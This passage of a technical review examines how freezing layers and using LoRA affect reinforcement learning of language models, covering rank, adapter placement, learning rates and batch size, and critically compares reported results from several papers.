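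| Policy | Offensive replies provoked | Distinct three-word sequences in the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before RL | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| RL, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| RL, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| RL, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 23.3% |

With the KL weight α at 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The policy had collapsed onto one successful kind of question even though four fifths of its layers were frozen. All three runs had the same number of frozen layers, and only the KL weight determined whether the policy was varied or repetitive. Freezing this many layers is therefore no substitute for a KL penalty, at least when the reward is a classifier.

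GopherCite answers questions and supports its answers with quotations. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* follows the red-teaming setup but freezes fewer layers, training 32 of 80. The team noted this difference in a footnote but didn't explain it. They tried KL weights of 0.05 and 0.1 and chose 0.1. After 520 steps of RL, raters judged 60.9% of the model's first answers to factual questions both plausible and supported by the quotation, up from 50.4% for the supervised model. On questions that needed longer explanations, the figure rose from 36.4% to 46.3%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but RL on these 32 layers does seem to have helped.

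Freezing layers may also have limited how much reward the policy gained. When the team sampled 64 answers from the supervised model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, 80% passed on the factual questions. Selecting answers this way therefore gave better results than the RL policy usually produced on its first attempt. The frozen layers might explain part of that gap, but so might the KL penalty or the short training run. Testing whether freezing contributed would have required a full-parameter run for comparison.

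Both papers describe the frozen layers as kept at their pretrained values, yet each policy starts from a supervised model in which everything except the embeddings had been trained. Taken literally, that description would combine lower layers from the pretrained model with upper layers from the supervised one. A developer who repeats the recipe should freeze the layers at their values after supervised training, so that RL starts from the supervised model.

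Sparrow, the dialogue agent in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, avoids the problem because the team used the same cut every time they fine-tuned the model, including for the reward models. The policy, the original model and three reward models could then share one 64-layer trunk, each adding 16 layers of its own. That makes 64 + 5 × 16 = 144 layers, compared with 400 for five separate 80-layer models. This only works if the developer chooses the cut before training the reward models. The team compared training data and rewards for Sparrow, but not cuts.

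Outside DeepMind, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) presented *trlX*, an open-source library for large-scale RLHF. Users can freeze layers by changing one number, `num_layers_unfrozen`, which sets how many layers to train. The default of −1 trains all of them. LoRA has a separate setting.

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) used trlX to train a PPO baseline on FLAN-T5-large with two layers unfrozen. It searched 16 combinations of learning rate and KL coefficient on one task and used the best for all the others, but it didn't search over the number of unfrozen layers. If two layers were too few, the baseline would have made PPO look weaker than it is.

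### What controlled tests have found

A useful test would train the same policy several times on the same prompts and reward, varying only which layers are trained, and would include a full-parameter run. We know of no such comparison for RLHF with a learned preference model.

Li and colleagues come closest, using GRPO with verifiable rewards on a vision-language model. They divided its layers into thirds and froze one third at a time. Their vision score counts questions the model answers correctly with the image but incorrectly when a black image replaces it. The alignment score counts problems it solves both from the image and from a written description of it. The text score is accuracy on mathematics problems without images. The last column below is the average of their results on three visual mathematics benchmarks, MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse.

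| Training | Vision | Alignment | Text | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34 | 21 | 26 | 34.0 |
| RL, nothing frozen | 33 | 29 | 34 | 33.3 |
| RL, early third frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 34.6 |
| RL, middle third frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 32.6 |
| RL, late third frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 33.2 |

Freezing the early third did no visible harm, which fits the usual practice. With the late third frozen, the text score still rose from 26 to 34, the same as with nothing frozen, and alignment rose by six points instead of eight. These results don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that freezing the late third eliminates the gains from RL. Freezing the middle third gave the best text score, although they describe that third as necessary for the gains too.

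Most of these differences are probably too small to interpret. The three skill scores are all whole percentages, so each test may have had 100 questions. If so, a score of 34 has a standard error of almost 5 points, and a two-point gap means very little. On the benchmarks, full RL did slightly worse on average than no RL, so there was no average gain that freezing could reduce. The run with nothing frozen may also not be a matched control, because it comes from the original training recipe and the frozen runs used a smaller batch.

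In another experiment, the same team took models from three training recipes and reset some layers to their pre-RL values after training. With the early third reset, the models still beat their pre-RL versions by 3 to 5 points on alignment and 1 to 4 points on text. But resetting the late third gave similar gains of 2 to 8 points on alignment and 0 to 4 on text. In one recipe, resetting both the middle and late thirds raised the text score to 79, far above the full RL model's 62. This odd result suggests that the scores are noisy, or that mixing layers has effects of its own.

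The freezing runs all trained at least two thirds of the layers, while DeepMind trained only one fifth for Sparrow. The runs therefore offer modest support for freezing the early layers in visual mathematics, but very little guidance on freezing as large a share as DeepMind did.

### Does RL need to change every layer?

Full-parameter RL changes a similar share of the weights in every layer. This seems to be a reason against freezing layers, since freezing them prevents changes that full training would have made.

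An even spread of changes across layers is weaker evidence than it seems that every layer matters, because Adam would produce roughly that spread either way. Adam scales each weight's step to that weight's own past gradients, so a layer with small gradients can take steps about as large as a layer with big ones, even if its changes do little for the reward. The changes can also be less even in size than in number. In the models that Li and colleagues examined, both supervised training and RL made the largest changes in the middle layers.

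To find out whether the lower layers need to change, we have to train the model with them frozen. If training only the upper layers reaches the same reward as full training, then full training's changes to the lower layers were unnecessary for that task. If the reward is lower, the frozen layers may lack something the task requires, or the upper layers may need a different learning rate.

### Choosing the cut

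Published results can't settle the choice, so a developer has to test it on the model and reward in question. Two or three depths are enough to start with, such as training the top 4, 8 and 16 layers of a 32-layer model, or whatever memory allows. If a full-parameter run is too expensive, a smaller model from the same family can serve as a rough control, although the best fraction of layers to train may differ between sizes.

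Each depth needs its own short search for a learning rate. Otherwise the test may only show which depth suits the developer's initial rate. The starting model, prompts, reward model and batch size should stay the same across depths. At regular intervals, the developer saves the policy and measures its reward and its KL divergence from the reference model on the same held-out prompts.

The runs should then be compared at equal drift. Suppose a run with 4 trained layers ends at a reward of 1.8 and a KL divergence of 12, and a second run with 16 trained layers ends at a reward of 2.1 and a KL divergence of 20. If the second run's reward was also 1.8 when its KL divergence passed 12, the extra layers have shown no advantage at that level of drift, and the first run might also reach 2.1 with a lower KL penalty. If the second run had already reached 2.0 at a KL divergence of 12, the extra layers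 were helping.

Repeating one depth with a different random seed shows how large a difference can arise by chance. The developer can then choose the fewest layers whose reward at equal drift is within that margin of the best run. If the reward comes from a learned preference model, people or a separate judge should also compare answers from the final candidates, because a run at one depth may score higher only by exploiting the model's mistakes. If reward at equal drift is still rising at the largest depth that fits in memory, the frozen trunk is probably too restrictive, and LoRA on every layer is the natural alternative.

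## Setting rank, placement and learning rate for LoRA in reinforcement learning

Training with LoRA requires choosing which weight matrices get adapters, as well as the rank, the scaling constant α, the learning rate and the batch size. A bad choice for any of these can make LoRA look much weaker than full training. Nearly all the evidence comes from RL on mathematics with verifiable rewards, so applying it to RLHF with a learned preference model takes some extrapolation.

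### The experiments behind the usual advice

Most current advice is based on *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman published with Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. LoRA and full training work best at different learning rates, so comparing them at a single rate favours one of them. The team therefore tried a range of learning rates for every setup and compared the setups using the best rate for each.

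For the first RL experiments, they trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They avoided Qwen models because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what RL has added. They used a plain policy gradient with a reward for a correct final answer. Each response's advantage was its reward minus the average for its group, as in GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation.

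At its best learning rate, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full training on both datasets, even at rank 1, within the precision that noisy RL runs allow. LoRA also did well over a wider range of learning rates than full training.

A larger experiment used the Qwen3-8B base model and DeepMath, a bigger and generally harder dataset, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Models trained with LoRA at different ranks and with full training improved at almost the same rate. They also scored similarly on problems outside the training data from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With both methods, responses grew longer and the models began to backtrack and check their work.

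### Which matrices get adapters

The safest choice is to put adapters on all the large matrices in every layer. A typical layer has four in attention, which moves information between tokens, and three in the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. Hu and colleagues originally recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later projects followed that recommendation.

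Thinking Machines Lab found that attention-only adapters did clearly worse than feed-forward-only adapters, both in supervised training and in RL on MATH. Feed-forward-only adapters did about as well as adapters everywhere. In a supervised test on Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters of rank 256 (0.25 billion weights) did worse than feed-forward adapters of rank 128 (0.24 billion), so the number of trained weights can't explain the gap.

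The team's tentative explanation is based on the effect of a single small training step. A step on one token changes the model's prediction for another token by an amount that depends on how closely the gradients of the two predictions align, summed over all the trained matrices. The matrices with the most weights contribute most to that sum. With adapters everywhere, the sum is about the same as in full training, so early learning looks the same. Attention-only adapters leave out most of the sum.

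Mixture-of-experts models have many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. In its supervised test of such a model, Thinking Machines Lab gave each expert its own adapter and divided the total rank by the number of active experts. With eight active experts, a total rank of 32 gives each expert an adapter of rank 4.

Giving important layers a higher rank than the rest works well in supervised training, but it lowered accuracy in one RL experiment. Sawant (2026), in *Gradient-Based LoRA Rank Allocation Under GRPO*, used the size of each layer's gradients to set each layer's rank in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With the same total number of adapter weights, accuracy on GSM8K was 70.0%, against 74.5% when every layer had the same rank. This is one small model and one dataset, but it gives no reason to use uneven ranks in RL.

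When adapters are poorly placed, the reward rises more slowly from the first steps than it does with adapters everywhere, and raising the rank doesn't close the gap.

### How much rank the reward can use

For RL, Hugging Face recommends a rank between 1 and 32, whatever the size of the dataset. It bases this on Thinking Machines Lab's estimate of how much information a policy can learn from each response.

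In supervised training, every token of a good answer tells the model something, at around one bit per token. In policy-gradient RL the model wrote the response itself, and the update for that response is

G = A · ∇ log π(y | x)

where A is the advantage and the second factor is the gradient of the response's log-probability. Once the response exists, that gradient is the same whatever reward it gets. Only A depends on the reward function, so the update can't carry more information about the reward function than A does. If A can take n distinct values, that is at most log₂ n bits. A reward that only marks answers right or wrong gives at most one bit per response.

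The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per response. A rank-1 adapter has 3 million weights, more than nine times that number. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work which found that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits. The team applies the same count to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with RL. Its training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question, which gives 5.3 million bits. The team predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's result.

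A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per response, and only when right and wrong answers are equally likely. If the model gets 10% of its answers right, each reward carries about 0.47 bits. If it gets every answer wrong, the rewards carry no information and the policy doesn't learn.

A preference model's score can carry more information than a checker's pass/fail verdict because it is graded. If the score has 256 distinguishable levels, or 8 bits, the same 320,000 responses could carry up to 2.56 million bits. A rank-1 adapter storing 2 bits per weight could still hold that, but its capacity would be only about twice what is needed, instead of nineteen times. Much of a reward model's score is probably noise, so the useful amount should be smaller. Even if all 8 bits were useful, rank 8 or 16 would leave plenty of room.

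Classic PPO complicates the estimate further, because its value model gives each token its own advantage. A value model trained only on earlier scores would add no new information about the reward. But the value model usually starts as a copy of the reward model, so from the first batch its predictions add information about people's preferences. The one-bit figure therefore doesn't directly apply to PPO with a reward model, and Thinking Machines Lab warns that the claim may hold only for policy-gradient methods with a single reward at the end of each response.

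### Training with thirteen weights

If the count of bits is right, adapters much smaller than rank 1 should also work. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested this with a method they call TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. TinyLoRA keeps only the largest pieces (two in the main experiments). The matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are random and frozen. Training changes only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and many weight matrices can share these numbers, so a whole model can have as few as one trained weight.

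The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and a check for correct answers. These are its scores after training on MATH problems, where the last column averages six mathematics benchmarks:

| Trained weights | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
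| 7.6 billion (full training) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training 13 weights gave about two thirds of the average gain from full training, and training 196 gave 87%. The figures for the untrained model and for full training come from another project, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

The best-known result, 91% on GSM8K from training 13 weights, comes from separate runs trained on GSM8K itself. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in their text but 88.2% in their results table, so the gain could be 15 points or about 3. The gains on harder benchmarks are better evidence that training so few weights can improve performance.

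On GSM8K, RL reached 91% accuracy with 13 trained weights and 95% with 120, while supervised training with adapters of the same sizes reached 83% and 84%. This gap is expected from the number of bits the adapter has to learn under each method, since in supervised training it has to learn the wording of the examples as well as what makes them correct.

Llama models, however, generally needed about ten times as many trained weights as Qwen models to do equally well, and with fewer than five they barely improved. Morris and colleagues suspect that Qwen was pretrained on similar problems. They also suggest that the model already has the knowledge needed for GSM8K, and that RL mainly has to change the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. Teaching a preference that pretraining didn't cover may require training more weights.

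### Room to learn is not enough

An adapter may be able to represent a good policy that training never finds. Morris and colleagues found limited evidence of this when they increased the number of frozen pieces of W used in TinyLoRA. Going from one piece to two helped a little, but using more made the results worse, which they attributed to a harder optimization problem.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) test this more directly in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B by RL with an ordinary rank-64 adapter. They then trained a TinyLoRA copy to imitate it through on-policy distillation, in which the copy writes responses and the rank-64 model supplies a target at every token. On mathematics, this gave about 10% more reward than training TinyLoRA directly by RL for the same number of steps. TinyLoRA had the same number of weights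 in both cases, so direct RL had not used all of the adapter's capacity.

For this reason, a rank well above the theoretical minimum makes sense. A rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 48 million weights, which take up roughly 0.8 GB with their gradients and optimizer state. Rank 1 would save very little memory and can cause practical trouble. Morris and colleagues found that vLLM supported no rank below 4, so they had to merge the adapter into the base weights for generation and then correct for the small numerical differences between vLLM and the trainer.

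A rank is too low if the reward levels off early, raising the learning rate doesn't help, and a run at four times the rank keeps improving.

### Keeping α fixed when the rank changes

Thinking Machines Lab recommends α = 32 in the multiplier α/r, and could not improve on it.

Dividing by r keeps runs at different ranks comparable. The product BA is a sum of r rank-one terms, each formed from a column of B and the matching row of A. At the first training step, each term changes by the same amount on average, so without the division the total change would grow in proportion to r. In Thinking Machines Lab's runs, the early learning curves were so similar across ranks that the team worried a bug was preventing the rank setting from taking effect.

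Some developers instead raise α along with the rank, for example by setting α to 2r. The multiplier α/r then stays at 2 and no longer shrinks to offset the higher rank. Going from rank 8 to rank 64 at the same learning rate makes the first updates eight times as large, so comparing the two ranks mostly tests the effect of a higher effective learning rate.

There is also no need to tune α separately. With the Adam optimizer, four settings seem to matter: α, the learning rates of A and B, and the size of A's random starting values. Thinking Machines Lab shows that only two combinations of them affect training:

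- α × (starting size of A) × (learning rate of B), which sets how fast the model changes at first
- (starting size of A) ÷ (learning rate of A), which sets how many steps it takes for A to move well away from its random start

Doubling α has the same effect as doubling the learning rate of B alone. A wrong α therefore causes the same problems as a wrong learning rate, so it is simpler to leave α at 32 and adjust the learning rate.

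### When a higher rank makes training collapse

*Structure Over Scale*, presented at ICML 2026, systematically tested ranks under GRPO and found that raising the rank past a threshold made the policy fail suddenly and permanently at moderate batch sizes, whereas in ordinary use a rank that is too high should only waste memory. The paper calls this failure rank collapse and notes that the literature on supervised training has no equivalent.

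The paper's explanation is that a reward based only on whether the answer is right gives little information about how to answer, so a high-rank adapter has enough freedom to find degenerate solutions that earn the reward without coherent reasoning. The paper supports this by analysing the learned weight changes, and finds that adapters whose structure restricts high-rank changes do better than both LoRA and full-parameter training.

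This is hard to reconcile with Thinking Machines Lab's finding that rank made almost no difference. Freedom alone can't be the cause of the collapse, because full training has the most freedom and, according to *Structure Over Scale*, shows only a milder form of the problem. Something about how high-rank LoRA trains must contribute, and the size of its updates is an obvious candidate. If α/r stays constant as the rank rises, updates grow with the rank, and past some point they will be large enough to ruin the policy. Even with α fixed, the best learning rate changes somewhat with rank in long runs. Thinking Machines Lab chose the best learning rate for each rank, which would have excluded any rate at which a high-rank run collapsed.

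Both results could therefore be right, since high ranks may cause collapse only when the learning rate is unsuitable. This remains a guess until someone repeats the collapse experiment with α fixed and the learning rate tuned separately for each rank. A developer who sees a collapse at high rank can test this quickly by repeating the run with a learning rate three to ten times lower. If the run still collapses, they can return to rank 16 without losing any demonstrated benefit.

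### The learning rate

The usual starting point for LoRA's learning rate is ten times the best rate for full training. Thinking Machines Lab found this ratio in both its supervised and RL experiments. To measure it more exactly, the team searched for the best rates for 14 Llama and Qwen models in supervised training, then fitted a formula based on each model's width. The best multiplier for LoRA was 9.8, and it didn't depend on width.

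Nobody has a good explanation for this ratio. Thinking Machines Lab tried to derive it and got the model's width divided by 2α. For a width of 4,096 and α = 32, that gives 64, far from the ratio observed in experiments.

Short runs may need a higher learning rate. B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect at first, and the adapter learns faster as B grows. A short run spends a larger share of its steps in this slow phase. The team suggests about 15 times the full-training rate for runs of under about 100 steps, but calls the evidence anecdotal.

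Two groups have repeated parts of this work. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3-3B on mathematics problems for 500 steps, using a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for a rank-1 LoRA adapter and 10⁻⁶ for full training. The training reward curves matched. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports that on Qwen3-4B, with small amounts of data, LoRA matched full training in both supervised training and RL, and that its best learning rate was again about ten times that of full training.

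*Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Li and Wang, 2026) reports a different result from nearly the same settings. The experiments used rank-32 adapters on all seven matrices, an α of 32, and learning rates of 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 10⁻⁶ for full training. After 500 updates, LoRA scored lower than full training on MATH500 for all five models. Qwen2.5-7B solved 65.7% of the problems on a single attempt with LoRA, compared with 75.0% with full training and about 32% before RL. FineMath-Llama-3B solved about 18% with LoRA, compared with 35% with full training.

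Tian and colleagues took their learning rates from common practice and report no search for better ones. The tenfold rule applies to the best rate for full training, so multiplying an untested rate by ten may miss the best LoRA rate by a wide margin. On Qwen2.5-7B, their LoRA policy seems to have trained too slowly. With eight attempts at each problem, it solved 86.4% of them, close to full training's 88.8%, but it was less reliable on a single attempt. The large batches of 672 responses may also have held LoRA back. Either way, their result is a reason not to use the tenfold rule without a search.

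Three learning rates spaced by a factor of about three, such as 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, are enough for a first search. Zhu and colleagues searched the same range for their rank-64 adapters. If the lowest or highest rate works best, the developer should extend the range in that direction. When the rate is too low, the reward barely rises and the KL divergence from the reference model stays near zero. When it is too high, the reward may jump and then fall, while the KL divergence rises sharply and responses become repetitive or run to the length limit. The developer should compare rates at equal drift, as when choosing a frozen-layer cut.

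### Other kinds of adapter

Researchers have proposed many variations on LoRA. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than a dozen methods by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, on about 17,400 mathematics problems with checkable answers. The training algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets the probability of good tokens rise further before clipping. The adapters had rank 32 unless the table gives another rank, and α was 64.

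| Method | How it differs from LoRA | Reported average | Plain mean of the six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | – | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Full training | Trains every weight | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | – | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | Lower rank | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | Lowest rank | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| DoRA | Trains the size and direction of weights separately | 46.6 | 40.6 |
| AdaLoRA | Adjusts the rank of each matrix during training | 44.2 | 38.1 |
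| LoRA+ | Higher learning rate for B than for A | 43.9 | 38.0 |
| VeRA | Freezes random A and B, trains only scaling factors | 40.7 | 34.9 |
| MiLoRA | Starts from the smallest pieces of W | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| PiSSA | Starts from the largest pieces of W | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Yin and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusions that DoRA is better than both LoRA and full training, that very small adapters lack the capacity to learn reasoning, and that developers should stop using standard LoRA for RL with verifiable rewards.

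The averages that Yin and colleagues report don't match the benchmark scores listed beside them. For most of the trained models, the reported average is about six points above the plain mean of those scores, but for the untrained model it is only four points above. By the plain mean, rank-32 LoRA gained nothing from RL. This suggests that the LoRA run trained badly, probably because of the learning rate. They used 10⁻⁵ for every method in the main comparison, including full training. If the best rates for LoRA and full training differ by a factor of ten, using the same rate for both puts at least one at a disadvantage.

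The differences are also no larger than the effects of some other choices. Changing the algorithm from DAPO to GRPO lowered LoRA's reported average from 42.5 to 40.5, as much as going from rank 32 to rank 1. On a 7-billion-parameter model, DoRA's lead over LoRA shrank to 0.2 points (55.0 against 54.8). The poor result at rank 1 may still reflect a real limit, because the model tested had already learned to write long chains of reasoning and may have used up the easy gains that a tiny adapter can capture. But a general lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation, since TinyLoRA improved another model by training only 13 weights.

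Tian and colleagues found the opposite order, with DoRA behind LoRA on MATH500 for all five models. Rounding was part of the reason. DoRA trains a separate number for the size of each group of weights. The model computed with these numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.008 apart, but 500 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ move a number by only about 0.005, even if every step goes the same way. Many of the updates therefore disappeared when the system converted the numbers to 16 bits. Developers trying DoRA would do better to keep these numbers in 32 bits.

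The failures of PiSSA and MiLoRA are much too large to be noise, and Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) also report in *GeoRA* that both methods become unstable in RL with verifiable rewards. Yin and colleagues think PiSSA fails because it forces training to change the largest pieces of W, which RL normally leaves alone. They say MiLoRA starts so close to zero that its training drifts back to those same pieces. Starting near zero can't be the full explanation, since ordinary LoRA starts at exactly zero and doesn't collapse. Both methods also change the starting size of A and B, which, according to Thinking Machines Lab's analysis, changes how fast the adapter learns at a given learning rate, so a lower learning rate might prevent the failures. Until someone shows that it does, ordinary LoRA is the safer choice.

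### Batch size

Thinking Machines Lab found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full training, and that a higher rank doesn't help. This is probably because the product BA is harder to optimize than W itself. The result comes from supervised training on 10,000 examples, where both methods did best with small batches.

Hugging Face advises keeping the effective batch size below 32, which makes little sense for RL if it means 32 responses. Thinking Machines Lab's MATH run drew 32 responses for every problem, so a batch below 32 would not have held one full group. With groups of eight, a batch of 32 covers only four prompts, and a prompt whose eight answers are all right or all wrong contributes nothing to the update. In the one direct test in RL, Yin and colleagues found little effect, reporting an average of 43.0 with a batch of 32 and 42.5 with a batch of 128.

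A developer can therefore start with the batch size that works for full training, then try one run with half as many prompts per update and the same number of responses per prompt. The developer should compare the two runs after the same total number of responses. If the smaller batch gives clearly higher reward, the larger one was probably reducing LoRA's reward.

### A starting configuration

| Setting | First value to try |
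|---|---|
| Matrices with adapters | All attention and feed-forward matrices, in every layer |
| Other weights | Frozen, including the normalization and output layers |
| Rank | 16 for every matrix |
| Scaling | α = 32, divided by the rank |
| Starting values | Random for A, zero for B |
| Dropout in the adapter | None |
| Learning rate | Ten times the best full-training rate, or a search over 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ |
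| Learning rate schedule | Constant |
| Batch size | The same as for full training |

Most of the tuning effort should go to the learning rate. Once it is settled, one more run at rank 64, with α still at 32, shows whether rank 16 was limiting the policy. This check is more useful in RLHF than in mathematics, because a preference model's graded scores may carry more information than a checker's pass-or-fail results, and the experiments that found rank 1 sufficient all used checkers.

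## Comparing the reward that LoRA and full training reach

LoRA and full training can reach different rewards for reasons unrelated to which weights they train. In their survey of LoRA, Li and colleagues explain how methods work instead of ranking them by score, because differences in models, datasets and evaluations often make the scores hard to compare fairly.

### What a fair comparison needs

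Both runs should start from the same policy, use the same prompts and train against the same reward model. Two reward models trained on the same human rankings can still score particular answers differently, so a policy trained against the better one has an advantage unrelated to LoRA.

Each method also needs its own search for a learning rate. *AERO* (2026), which proposes a way to use less feedback in online RLHF, trained against a learned preference model and used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for its full-parameter runs. At that rate, a LoRA run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct barely improved, so anyone who tried only that rate would have concluded that LoRA doesn't work. The team settled on 2 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA, forty times higher. The LoRA and full-parameter runs used different models, so they can't be used to compare how much reward each method reaches.

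*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) measured the effect more precisely in a supervised experiment on classifying prompts by safety. It trained a classifier with each method, using 15 random seeds. At the first pair of learning rates, LoRA scored about two points below full training. With a rate chosen for each method on validation data, LoRA scored 84.45% and full training 84.07%.

One run of each method isn't enough to compare them. With the first learning rate, that classifier's LoRA score had a standard deviation of about 2 points across seeds. If two equally good methods both varied that much, single runs of each would typically differ by nearly 3 points. With the better rate, LoRA's standard deviation fell to 0.65 points, so a badly chosen rate can make results noisier as well as worse.

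To claim that two methods are equal, researchers should also decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin. In the classifier experiment, the interval ran from 0.75 points in LoRA's favour to zero, well within the margin of 2 points. The lack of a significant difference is much weaker evidence, since small, noisy experiments usually don't produce one.

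LoRA and full-training runs should be compared at equal drift from the starting model, and their final answers should be judged by something other than the training reward, as when choosing which layers to freeze. Also comparing the runs after the same number of steps shows which method learns faster.

### Google's comparison with learned reward models

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), the Google paper that gave the speed and memory ranges cited earlier, compared LoRA with full training on six datasets. For each dataset, one fixed reward model scored the responses from both methods. The policies were PaLM 2 models in three sizes (S, XS and XXS, from largest to smallest) and, for questions about images, Gemini Pro. The team trained them using a form of REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient algorithm, with a value model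 and a KL penalty. In the LoRA runs, both the policy and the value model had adapters.

A larger model, PaLM 2 L, judged the text and phone-control results. It compared each summary with one from an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 S, once in each order. A summary won only if the judge preferred it both times.

In the table below, the last row is for Gemini Pro and the others are for PaLM 2 S. Memory and speed are relative to full training.

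| Task | Measure | Before RL | Full | LoRA, best rank | LoRA, rank 16 | Peak memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | Judged harmless | 75.5% | 96.6% | 98.2% | 96.4% | 80% | 1.3× |
| Helpful answers | Win rate | 50% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 75% | 1.15× |
| Reddit summaries | Win rate | 50% | 87% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 75% | 1.15× |
| Message summaries | Win rate | 50% | 73.2% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 80% | 1.05× |
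| Phone control | Accuracy | 77.7% | 81.6% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 74% | 1.2× |
| Questions about images | Gain in accuracy | 0 | +5.5 | +3.9 | +3.1 | 74% | 1.24× |

LoRA does better than full training on three tasks and worse on three. On Reddit summaries, RL raised the win rate by 37 points with full training and 36.5 with LoRA. The speed figures cover the whole RL loop, including generating and scoring responses. Sidahmed and colleagues found that both methods needed a similar number of steps, so the time LoRA saves on each step also shortens the whole run.

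The comparison holds the reward model and prompts fixed, and its judge is separate from the reward models. In a check on 50 samples, the judge agreed with people on 77.2% of summary comparisons and 90.7% of harmlessness ratings. But Sidahmed and colleagues report no repeated runs with different seeds and no KL divergences, so readers can't tell how much the scores vary by chance or whether one method moved further from the starting model to reach them. LoRA leads by only 2.3 points on message summaries, where the test set's size of 500 examples alone gives the difference between two win rates a standard error of almost 3 points.

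Another reason the harmlessness result is weak evidence is that almost any policy can score well by declining difficult requests, which leaves little room for one method to beat the other. The smallest PaLM 2 model also reached 96.6% with both methods, although its answers won fewer than 6% of comparisons when the team trained it for helpfulness.

It is also unclear how carefully the team tuned the learning rate for RL. For the reward models, they list separate best rates, such as 10⁻⁵ for full training and 10⁻⁴ for LoRA on Reddit summaries. For RL on the same summaries, they give a single rate of 10⁻⁵, chosen from five candidates. If both methods used it, one probably trained at a poor rate, more likely LoRA, because its best rate is usually about ten times that of full training. For questions about images, the single RL rate was only 10⁻⁸, which might explain why LoRA gained less there.

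The LoRA runs had adapters only on the attention matrices. Thinking Machines Lab later found this placement clearly worse than adapting the feed-forward matrices, at least in RL on mathematics, so LoRA might have done better with a different placement.

### The effects of rank and model size

Sidahmed and colleagues' headline figures compare LoRA's best rank on each dataset with a single full-training result, which gives LoRA more chances to score well by luck. Using only the rank-16 column in the table removes that advantage. LoRA's lead on harmlessness then becomes a tie, and its deficit on questions about images grows from 1.6 points to 2.4. The other four results stay the same because rank 16 was already the best rank for those datasets.

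The paper contradicts itself on whether rank matters. The team write in the text that LoRA policies improve as the rank rises, but report in a table caption that results don't vary significantly with rank. Going from rank 1 to rank 16 on PaLM 2 S raised the win rate by 3.4 points for helpful answers, 1.5 for Reddit summaries and 2.4 for message summaries, but lowered the harmlessness score by 1.8 points. Rank 8 also did worse than rank 4 on helpful answers and message summaries. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise.

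The exception is phone control, where rank 16 reached 86.4% but rank 1 scored 77.7%, the same as before RL. Rank 1 has been enough to match full training in mathematics, but this result suggests that it may not work with every reward. The attention-only placement or an unsuitable learning rate could also have caused the failure.

The smaller PaLM 2 models, with LoRA at rank 16, gave less consistent results:

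| Task | XS before RL | XS full | XS LoRA | XXS before RL | XXS full | XXS LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | 70.3% | 96.1% | 97.4% | 66.7% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Helpful answers | – | 53.5% | 52.5% | – | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Reddit summaries | 33.6% | 77.7% | 79.5% | 16.0% | 48.4% | 31.7% |
| Message summaries | 48.1% | 64.3% | 65.5% | 14.1% | 33.7% | 31.7% |
| Phone control | 48.5% | 52.4% | 69.4% | 24.3% | 11.7% | 14.6% |

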